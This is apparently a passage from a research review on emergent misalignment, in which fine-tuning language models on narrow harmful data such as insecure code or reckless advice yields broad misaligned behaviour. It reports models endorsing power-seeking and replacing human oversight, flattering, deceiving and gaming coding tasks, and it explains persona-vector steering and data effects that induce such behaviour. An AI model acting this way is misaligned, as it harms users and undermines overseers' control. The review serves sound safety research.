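| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The controls make these results much more convincing. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the team trained a second set of adapters on the same questions with good answers. For the other, insecure code, it used a separate dataset of secure code. The bad answers produced an average shift of 0.233 and the good ones −0.023, a slight improvement in behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject is therefore mostly harmless, and the bad answers cause the shift. The one clear exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code.

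Ministral is also the model whose shift is most plausibly explained by lost competence. It lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability and shifted less than half as far. Across all the models and datasets, loss of ability was only weakly related to the shifts in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, the four behaviours a less able model could most easily show by mistake.

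Gupta's objection about cut-offs matters less for comparisons between models than for single rates. Domingues and colleagues recalculated everything with 15 combinations of cut-offs, and only neighbouring models in the middle of the table changed places.

Susceptibility had no clear relation to model size, but Betley and colleagues say in the supplement that larger and more capable models consistently show more emergent misalignment. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave about 50% misaligned answers, GPT-4o 20% and GPT-4o-mini almost none. The supplement also cites two studies in which Qwen3-32B was more affected than Qwen3-8B, whereas in EMERGE Qwen3-8B shifted more. The studies used different data and training settings, so both findings may be correct, but size alone doesn't reliably predict how a model will react.

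### Resistant models, or failed training?

Two of the newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed. The training may not have worked on them, so this doesn't show that their developers had made their values more robust.

Qwen3.8-27B misbehaved in 13.5% of its answers before the training and 13.7% afterwards. Domingues and colleagues point to its unusual design as a possible reason. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the mechanism by which most language models combine information from different parts of a text. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the adapter left untouched. The adapter changed other parts of all 64 layers, but it may have influenced this model much less than the other models.

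The model's behaviour supports this explanation. Two of the datasets taught behaviours that EMERGE also measures, so the researchers could check whether each model had learned the lesson itself:

| Model | Shift in flattery after training on it | Shift in invented facts after training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.675 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.535 | 0.930 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.053 | 0.010 |
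| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Qwen3.8-27B had not learned to invent facts or to flatter, so neither habit could have spread to its other behaviour. Gemma-4-31B had hardly learned them, so its low score is also hard to interpret. The check is coarse, with only 23 questions on invented facts and 71 on flattery, but the differences between models are very large.

The distance measure is a problem here too. All eight models were trained on the same number of examples with the same adapter settings, so by that measure they changed equally, but their makeups probably changed by very different amounts. To show that a model resists emergent misalignment, researchers would have to train it until it had learned the narrow task as well as the others had, and then compare the side effects.

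When the team trained the eight open models on the insecure-code dataset and then asked them Betley's original eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. The larger set of questions showed a change, with discrimination shifting by 0.18. So the dataset that made GPT-4o recommend a hitman had a much milder effect on these models, at least with this fairly light training.

### Which behaviours changed?

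Deception shows the largest average shift, at 0.429, but it is among the hardest behaviours to measure. The questions pressure a model to deny something it has been told is true, and the models did so 40% to 70% of the time even before the fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues argue that the benchmark these questions come from blurs the line between lying and following an instruction to role-play. The judges also agreed poorly with a human marker about deception, scoring 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

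The formula magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate rose by 12 percentage points from a starting rate of 70%, which gives a shift of about 0.4. The same rise from zero would give 0.12. Averaging the plain increases over the eight behaviours still puts the models in the same order, from about 45 percentage points for Ministral to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B.

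Hostility to humans is much better evidence. The questions ask whether the model agrees with statements about seeking power, replacing human oversight or having better moral intuitions than people. They are the most similar questions in EMERGE to the attitude surveys that researchers give to twins. Before the training, less than 1% of any model's answers were hostile. Afterwards the average was 23%, while the controls stayed close to zero. Agreement with the human marker was also high, at 1.00 and 0.72, though on few answers. However, the average includes the openly evil dataset, from which a model might be expected to learn hostility. The team also chose the blatant version of any dataset that came in both subtle and blatant versions.

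The eight behaviours largely rose and fell together. After allowing for differences between datasets, about 78% of the remaining variation lay along a single dimension of general misalignment. Betley's eight questions therefore predict the overall size of the change quite well, but they are much worse at showing what kind of change it was. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

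### Do changed answers show changed values?

Betley and colleagues avoid claiming that their models have misaligned goals. In their replies to the referees, they point out that the bad answers serve no common purpose, and that it made no important difference whether the instructions offered the model points or took them away. But someone without a plan can still have bad values if they have a lasting disposition to favour cruel or reckless options. The main question is whether the models have acquired such a disposition.

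One referee doubted the result because the misaligned answers were a minority and the experiments used a fairly high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. When the team repeated the test at lower temperatures, misaligned answers kept appearing, with no clear pattern, so they are not just a product of random sampling. Many behaviours changed together, which also suggests a general disposition more than a collection of separate habits. The answer's format had a strong effect, which suggests that this disposition depends on the situation and appears most when a question resembles the training examples.

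*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, an early attempt to reproduce the experiment, offers a different interpretation. On this view, fine-tuning removes a restraint, and the model then produces material it had always been able to produce. Doctors faced the same question about the schoolteacher's tumour, which might have created new urges or released old ones.

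Researchers can test the idea in language models by starting with a model that never had the restraint. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which has not gone through post-training. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate when trained on insecure code, but not when trained on secure code. Losing a restraint installed by post-training can't explain that difference.

The test has a weakness, however, because the base model answered everything with code. The researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task, where it can be hard to tell a harmful answer from insecure code. One answer, for instance, was a snippet that would make a web page display the words "join my cult". Wang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from versions of OpenAI's models that could chat normally but had not had safety training. These models became misaligned too.

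Gupta and colleagues would still classify most of this as behavioural evidence. It shows how often a particular model misbehaves under particular conditions, by a particular judge's standard. Several internal changes could produce the same rate, including a new preference for harm, a habit of playing villains and a general weakening of earlier training. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene inside the network and see which intervention stops the bad answers.

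## Why a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers have three main explanations for why a model trained on insecure code or bad medical advice also gives harmful answers about other subjects. The training may change what kind of character the model plays, it may change parts of the network that many behaviours depend on, or it may weaken the effects of earlier safety training.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the first explanation. In pre-training, a model learns to predict ordinary text, and it learns to imitate many kinds of people because predicting what someone will say next requires some understanding of that person. Post-training then settles on one character, the helpful assistant. On this account, the effect of a further training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Slipping a security flaw into a user's program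 implies malice, as Betley's group had suggested, and malicious people also give cruel advice, so a model trained to insert such flaws may start giving cruel advice as well.

When a user asks for the flawed code, writing it no longer implies bad character. In the same way, praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, but if the child is playing a bully in a school play, the praise teaches acting. If models infer what kind of person would write their training text, that would also explain why a model trained on old names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, since people who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century.

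Weak evidence of this kind could add up quickly. Suppose a malicious assistant starts out 1,000 times less likely than a helpful one, and each flawed program is twice as likely to come from the malicious one. Ten examples would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, making the two about equally likely. Ten more would make the malicious one about 1,000 times more likely. Training doesn't literally calculate odds, but Betley's dataset had 6,000 examples, far more than the twenty used here.

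The second explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on the new task. Some of those weights also affect other behaviour, which therefore changes too.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues for the third, in which insecure code weakens the restraint that post-training had placed on harmful text.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training settings, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

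### How to find a persona direction

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. In one model with 14 billion weights, the list has 5,120 numbers. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list, and a persona direction is one that corresponds to the kind of character the model is voicing.

The simplest way to find one comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps. The researchers ask a model the same questions under two sets of instructions, one telling it to be evil and the other telling it to be harmless. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or out of character. The researchers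 then average the activations over each set of answers and subtract:

persona vector = average activations when evil − average activations when harmless

Researchers test whether the direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model writes, which they call steering. If the direction corresponds to evil, the answers should become more evil even though the weights and the question stay the same.

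Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and steering with them produced the matching behaviour. Marks and colleagues note that instructions and training data both move a model along the same vectors, which suggests that fine-tuning works somewhat like telling the model what character to play. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models showed a trait more strongly when fine-tuning had shifted them further along its vector. Chen's group therefore proposed checking training data against the vectors before using it.

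These directions can form very early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at successive stages of training. A usable vector for evil appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and it could still steer the model after post-training. A vector for humour took much longer and had barely appeared by the end. An evil character is therefore available in the model long before anyone fine-tunes it on bad advice, so the narrow training doesn't have to create one.

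### OpenAI's "toxic persona"

Chen's method requires researchers to name a trait in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a method without that requirement in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

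The most powerful feature is most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak, and on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a role to play. The researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. In the study's main comparison, the amount its activity rose distinguished all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Its activity rose even in a model that was trained to game coding tasks and gave no misaligned answers on the main test.

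Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Some of what looks like malice may therefore be the model playing a sarcastic adviser, though the advice would be just as dangerous to a user who followed it.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with rewards instead of examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce whole answers, which might carry hidden traces of whatever wrote them. A reward is only a number, yet rewarding bad advice also caused broad misalignment. After this training, OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

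Their explanation combines the first two. Strengthening a misaligned persona reduces the training error because it makes the wrong answers in the training data more likely. The model also acquires the persona's many other behaviours.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Steering with a single feature made one of them give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had any effect, but only a fifth of the features the researchers picked by hand worked. How much a feature had shifted in fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked, so the size of an internal change is a poor guide to whether it matters.

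### Complications for the persona explanation

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This fits the idea that training data work as evidence about the assistant, because an answer in the assistant's voice is much stronger evidence of its character than a story about a villain. However, the question-and-answer pairs also differed from the documents in having a model's phrasing, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

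Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that is harder to reconcile with that idea. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment than the most up-voted ones, but the up-voted answers also caused some. A popular chemistry answer is little evidence that its author is malicious, so something else must contribute to the misalignment.

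Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play characters. If the training had only swapped a kind assistant for a cruel one, the model should still play other roles as well as before. They had models answer a moral foundations questionnaire, the kind used in twin studies, while playing 100 different people. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time. After training on secure code it did so 48% of the time, and after insecure code 73%. Answers to the same question from the same character also became less consistent, although training on secure code caused much of that change too.

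### Has the safety training worn away?

Giordani compared a pre-trained Qwen model, its post-trained version, and a copy of the post-trained version fine-tuned on insecure code. The post-trained model gave a low probability to a reply that began with a wish to kill dangerous humans. The other two gave it much higher probabilities, which were very similar to each other.

Giordani then took the average difference between the pre-trained and post-trained models' activations as an "alignment direction". In the early layers, the insecure-code model was close to the post-trained one, but in deeper layers it moved back towards the pre-trained one. The second most important direction of change on insecure code closely matched the most important one on toxic conversations. If post-training suppresses insecure code and toxic conversation through the same internal direction, weakening that suppression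 for code would also weaken it for conversation.

The drift shows that some of the effect of post-training was lost, but it doesn't rule out other changes, because Giordani measured movement only along the line between the two earlier models. The measurement would be the same if the model had also moved far in some other direction.

Zhang and colleagues provide a better test because they compared fine-tuned and pre-trained models question by question. If fine-tuning merely uncovered the pre-trained model, the two should be harmful on the same questions and to the same degree. On 1,414 everyday questions, the models' harmlessness scores correlated at only 0.30 on average, so one set of scores accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. The typical scores also usually differed.

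*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is a sign that the training erodes existing alignment, but concede that those models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. The correlation could also arise because models that start with higher scores have more room to drop.

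The strongest evidence that erosion doesn't fully explain the effect comes from OpenAI. In ordinary fine-tuning, its models without safety training became misaligned about as much as those with it. Wang and colleagues also found that training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. If the insecure code had destroyed what GPT-4o learned in safety training, so few examples of good programming could hardly have rebuilt it. Most of what it learned must have remained, which makes more sense if fine-tuning had selected a different character.

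### Why training takes the broad route

None of this explains why a model doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn to be reckless about medicine only, so the reason isn't that it has no way to represent this internally.

They first found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction for general misalignment, and that they could use this direction to control the misaligned behaviour. They then looked for a narrow solution by adding a penalty to the training:

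total error = error on the harmful task + λ × change in the model's answers elsewhere

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the retrained model gives every possible answer the same probability as the original did. With this penalty, the model learned the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned, and the narrow solution had its own direction.

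Both solutions therefore exist, and Soligo and colleagues found that the general one reached a lower error on the training data. It also withstood disturbances better, so random variation during training is less likely to move the model away from it. Finally, it had more influence in the pre-training distribution, meaning roughly that moving along it changes the model's predictions of ordinary text more. This last result is plausible because the difference between kind and cruel speakers matters throughout human writing, while people who are reckless about medicine but sensible about everything else are rare.

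According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the general solution also needs a smaller total change to the weights than the narrow one. People might expect it to need a larger change, because it alters behaviour more broadly.

A simple example shows how training comes to favour a broad change over a narrow one. Suppose that each small step along a "reckless about everything" direction reduces the training error by 3, and that a step of the same size along a "reckless about medicine" direction reduces it by 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves along each direction in proportion to how steeply the error falls, so it goes three times as far along the broad direction. Each step in that direction also reduces the error three times as much, so the broad direction accounts for nine-tenths of the total improvement.

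If every training example is reckless medical advice, a model that is reckless about everything makes no more errors on the examples than one that is reckless only about medicine. The narrowly reckless model must also recognise medical questions and behave well on all others, which ordinary training does not reward.

Training also seems unlikely to find the narrow solution by luck. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. No run that learned the advice as well as the others stayed much better aligned. They tested only one model and one dataset, so training may find a narrower solution more easily with other models or data.

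Soligo's team also reports that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a survey registered before the results were known. People who build these systems had apparently also assumed that a narrow lesson would not affect a model's wider behavior.

### Taking the persona out and putting it in

A direction that researchers find in a misaligned model might be a result of the training rather than a cause of the misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by extracting the directions from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights before anyone trained it to misbehave.

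Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Repeating this for four subjects gave four subspaces, each spanned by four directions. They overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would, and most of what they shared had little to do with writing style.

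Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations. For a single direction *u* of length 1, removal means

new activations = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

where *h* is the original list of activations and *h* · *u* is how far it extends along *u*. The model can then no longer use that direction for anything.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the bad advice produced 27.7% misaligned answers. Removing the subspace throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank gave 27.5%. Nadaf also did the reverse, adding the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while nearly all the answers stayed coherent. A random addition of the same size had no such effect at any dose.

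The first result is less impressive than it looks, because removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow lesson. A score for how well the model had learned to give the bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A lesson can't spread if the model hasn't learned it, as with the models in EMERGE that seemed resistant. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may already be part of the broader disposition, but acknowledges that the removal may have left the model unable to portray any bad character.

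Removing the subspace only after training, while the model was answering, reduced the misalignment by about a third. The subspace may therefore matter more for forming the disposition than for expressing it, or the model may have other ways to express it.

Nadaf also tried to prevent the weights from changing along the subspace, but 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Subtracting the persona component from the finished weight changes did not help either, since that component made up only 0.3% of them. The weight changes that produce a bad character evidently don't align in any simple way with the activations that express it.

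Nadaf takes the results as support for the idea that training data act as evidence about the author. The evidence for that reading is mixed:

- **The same code with different requests.** When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley's two datasets, insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The contrast that best supports the idea was therefore missing or even reversed. The model may have been too small to show it, since Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect of insecure code in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.
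- **The first step of training.** Insecure code did push the model towards misaligned answers harder than educational code, but only by about 7% of the push they shared. Ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. Most of the push therefore had nothing to do with anyone's intent, as the by-product explanation would suggest.
- **Bad advice on more subjects.** Four kinds of bad advice should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount of one kind. Spreading a fixed amount over four subjects did raise the probability of misaligned answers by more than the separate effects could explain. But the probability of good answers rose as well, and when Nadaf took both into account, the sign reversed.

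Whichever reading is right, the experiment in which Nadaf added the subspace shows that a direction already present in an ordinary model is enough to produce broad misalignment. These experiments don't explain why fine-tuning pushes the model along that direction.

### Shared parts and prior tendencies

Two models could share a direction and still compute it with different parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared parts among attention heads, the separate units of a model's attention mechanism. They fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-weight Qwen model, each on bad advice about a different subject: medicine, finance or extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far transplanting a head's output into the original model moved that model towards misalignment.

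Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings had been unrelated, the expected number would have been about 0.001. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Training subject | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
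| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Restoring fewer than 1% of the model's 576 heads removed about three-quarters of the misaligned answers in two of the copies. The heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Moving the three shared heads' outputs from one copy to another recovered between 59% and 119% of the original effect on which answers the model preferred.

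These figures come from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. The researchers also used answers written by the medical copy to rank the heads in all three copies, which may have exaggerated the overlap. More than half of the misalignment remained in the medical copy, so these heads can't be the whole mechanism.

A model's state before fine-tuning also influences where the misbehaviour appears. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on a question before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, and could predict 20% to 50% of the variation. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar directions. On one of their two measures, the shifts were more alike when the two kinds of question had overlapped more before fine-tuning. This may be why Betley's models misbehaved more when they had to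 answer in code.

### The same distance in different directions

The broad effects of narrow training don't require any break in smoothness. In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment rose steadily with the dose, though much faster at higher doses than at first. What made the change powerful was its direction. For a small change Δ in a model's makeup, the effect on some score for its values is approximately

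change in score ≈ steepest slope × size of Δ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the direction in which the score changes fastest. If the two coincide, cos θ is 1 and the change has its full effect. If they are at right angles, it has almost none.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given one. With 5,120 dimensions, a random nudge typically has about 1/√5,120, or 1/72, of its length along a particular direction. A nudge aimed along a persona direction therefore moves the model about 72 times as far along it as a random nudge of the same size. Both nudges move the model the same straight-line distance, so that distance is a poor guide to how much its values change.

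A Lipschitz bound is set by the steepest direction, even if the model hardly responds to changes in most others. Random disturbances would therefore make a model look far more stable than it is under training, because training moves it in directions where a small change has a large effect on the error. If one of those directions also controls what kind of character the model plays, the rest of its behaviour will change too.

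Nadaf altered activations, however, not weights, and the failed attempts to restrict the weights show that the two can't be treated as the same. The best evidence that a small change to weights can have broad effects is that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment, and that the general solution needs less total change than the narrow one. Trying to keep a model's values stable by limiting how far its weights could move would therefore favour the broad solution. Soligo's experiments kept the lesson narrow by penalising changes in the model's answers instead.

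## Gradual shift or sudden jump in trained models

A steep direction explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not whether the effect builds up gradually or arrives all at once. To find out, researchers change a model by increasing amounts and record how far its behaviour shifts each time. They have measured the amount of change in three ways:

- the share of bad examples in the training data
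- the number of training steps
- the distance that the weights move

The first two describe what researchers did to the model, and only the third describes its makeup.

### How much bad data does it take?

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each, mixing correct and incorrect answers in five proportions. They then asked questions unrelated to the training subject, and a judge scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (evil). The share of evil answers was:

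| Incorrect training data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25% or 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

Models trained on incorrect code gave no evil answers at any proportion. (The paper prints identical figures for health and finance, probably by mistake.)

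The paper's tables don't show the dramatic drop in ability and safety that its conclusion warns of when just 10% of the data is incorrect. At 10%, none of the models gave evil answers, and 3% of the coding model's answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples, and found lower thresholds. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data.

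The results disagree partly because the researchers used different good data. Wang's team mixed insecure code with secure code, while Dubiński's team mixed it with ordinary helpful conversation. A model trained on the second mixture can learn to behave badly only when a request looks like a coding task. Dubiński's team tested this by telling the model to write its answers as Python strings. With this instruction, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the training data, and 25.0% were misaligned when it made up 90%. Some misalignment appeared even at 5%.

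The same models seem to have a threshold above 90% on one test and below 5% on another. On the second test, most of the effect came from the first fifth of the bad data, and more than quadrupling the share of bad data from there added less than three percentage points.

The same group also trained models on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user felt bored on a fishing trip.

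A smooth average can hide sharp changes in how a model answers a particular question. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share of insecure code, while on others, including one that offers to grant the model a wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three proportions to check whether these patterns were due to chance, and the differences between peak and trough remained.

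### How a cut-off turns a slope into a step

Most of these studies count an answer as misaligned only if its score passes some cut-off, which can make a steady change look sudden. Suppose that each dose of bad data lowers a model's average alignment score by 10 points, from a starting score of 90. Individual answers vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge counts those below 30 as misaligned:

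| Dose | Average score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0% |
| 1 | 80 | 0% |
| 2 | 70 | 0% |
| 3 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50 | 2% |
| 5 | 40 | 16% |
| 6 | 30 | 50% |
| 7 | 20 | 84% |

The model changes by the same amount with each dose, but in the last column it appears unaffected for three doses and then collapses. A researcher who tested only doses 4 and 7 would report a jump from 2% to 84%. If the cut-off were 50 instead of 30, the collapse would appear two doses earlier, so two teams with different judges could find different thresholds in identical models.

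A temperature of 0, which Ouyang's team used, has a similar effect. At that setting, a model always picks the most probable next word, so an evil answer that is somewhat less likely than a harmless one will hardly ever appear, even if training has made it much more likely than it was before.

The real data show signs of hidden change. Wang and colleagues found that the activity of the "toxic persona" feature in their mixed-data models had already risen substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. In Ouyang's finance models with 50% subtle errors, the average evil score had risen from 1.00 to 1.05, but the evil rate was still zero.

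This evidence doesn't prove that the models' behaviour changed at a steady rate. Wang's feature also became more active in a model that never failed the main test, so a rise in the feature doesn't necessarily lead to harmful answers. The cut-off also matters less if answers fall into two distinct groups, such as sound advice and a plan to rob a bank, with little in between. Almost any cut-off would then give the same count, and a sudden rise in that count would be a real change in how often the model gives harmful answers. Researchers would need to publish the full spread of scores at each dose to tell these cases apart.

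### Does misalignment arrive suddenly during training?

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models about every five steps while training them on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, the two were about equally well aligned until step 8, after which the insecure-code model's alignment fell sharply. By then that model had seen about 1,000 examples, at 128 per step, and had already learned 93% of the coding task.

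In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last safe checkpoint. The timing varied from step 8 to step 36 of 40. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was at step 24 in one run and step 12 in another, though only the random seed differed.

This result also depends on a cut-off. Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. With more test questions, a smaller difference would have counted as significant, so the last safe checkpoint might have come earlier. The measure of task learning is limited too, because once a model writes insecure code nearly every time, further training can't raise its score much, though it may still be changing the model.

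When misalignment appears also depends on the training data. When the same researchers trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned only 39% of the task on average, and stopping early enough to avoid it always left more than a tenth of the task unlearned. Reckless medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the questions in their alignment test.

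Turner's team, which produced misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, reported a transition inside the network. A rank-1 adapter is convenient for this purpose because researchers can follow its direction through training. They compare its position at one step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later:

turn at step *t* = cosine of the angle between (*v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ) and (*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ)

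Here *v*ₜ is the adapter's list of weights at step *t*. The result is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line, because the earlier and later positions are then on opposite sides of *v*ₜ, and +1 if it has doubled back. Turner and colleagues found an abrupt turn, which they linked to the start of misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with risky financial advice and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They also saw a sudden turn, at around step 200, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. When they then trained the model on good advice and again on bad advice, the sudden turn did not recur. The adapter wavered throughout both phases, whether the model was getting better or worse.

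Rao and colleagues used only one model and mainly one subject, so their result doesn't show that Turner's was a fluke. But if the turn and the rise in misalignment don't coincide, one is unlikely to cause the other. Even if the adapter changes direction abruptly, it still moves in small steps, so the turn would not be a jump.

The same study shows how easily training data can create a false jump. The misaligned model seemed to recover after just 40 examples of good advice and then resisted further training on bad advice. The researchers later noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

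Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) make the clearest claim of a sudden jump, in *Subliminal Corruption*. They trained a small, old model, GPT-2, to be sycophantic and had it write sequences of random numbers. They then fine-tuned well-behaved copies of GPT-2 on between 100 and 8,000 of these sequences. A copy fine-tuned on 250 sequences gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time, a rise of more than 50 percentage points, and using more sequences made little further difference.

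The next smaller dose was 100, so we know only that the rise happened somewhere between 100 and 250 examples. It could have been steady over that range. The experiment also used a small language model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning to classify answers as sycophantic or not, which adds another cut-off. The same models' scores for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness got worse more gradually, especially beyond 500 sequences. If the network had passed a single breaking point, we might expect all these measures to change together.

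### Measuring the distance moved

Vir and Bhatnagar are among the few who report how far the weights moved. They compared the models trained on the sycophantic model's numbers with control models trained on an ordinary GPT-2's numbers. In straight-line distance, both kinds ended up about 40 to 45 units from the starting point and about 35 units from each other.

They conclude that the two moved in very similar directions, and that the corruption was only a small deviation from normal training. Geometry suggests otherwise. If two models each move 42 units from the same point and finish 35 units apart, the angle θ between their paths is given by

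cos θ = 1 − 35² / (2 × 42²) ≈ 0.65

which makes θ about 49 degrees. Random directions in a space this large would be almost 90 degrees apart, so the paths do have something in common, but they are far from identical. Two equal changes in makeup thus left one model sycophantic and the other not.

Distance measured in the network's internal activity has the same limitation. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four open models along seven directions related to alignment. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the models' movement during fine-tuning. Across 468 checkpoints, a monitor based on the seven directions missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases and raised a false alarm in 2.0% of the safe ones. Harmless fine-tuning could also move a model a long way, but the pattern of movement across all seven directions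 distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning.

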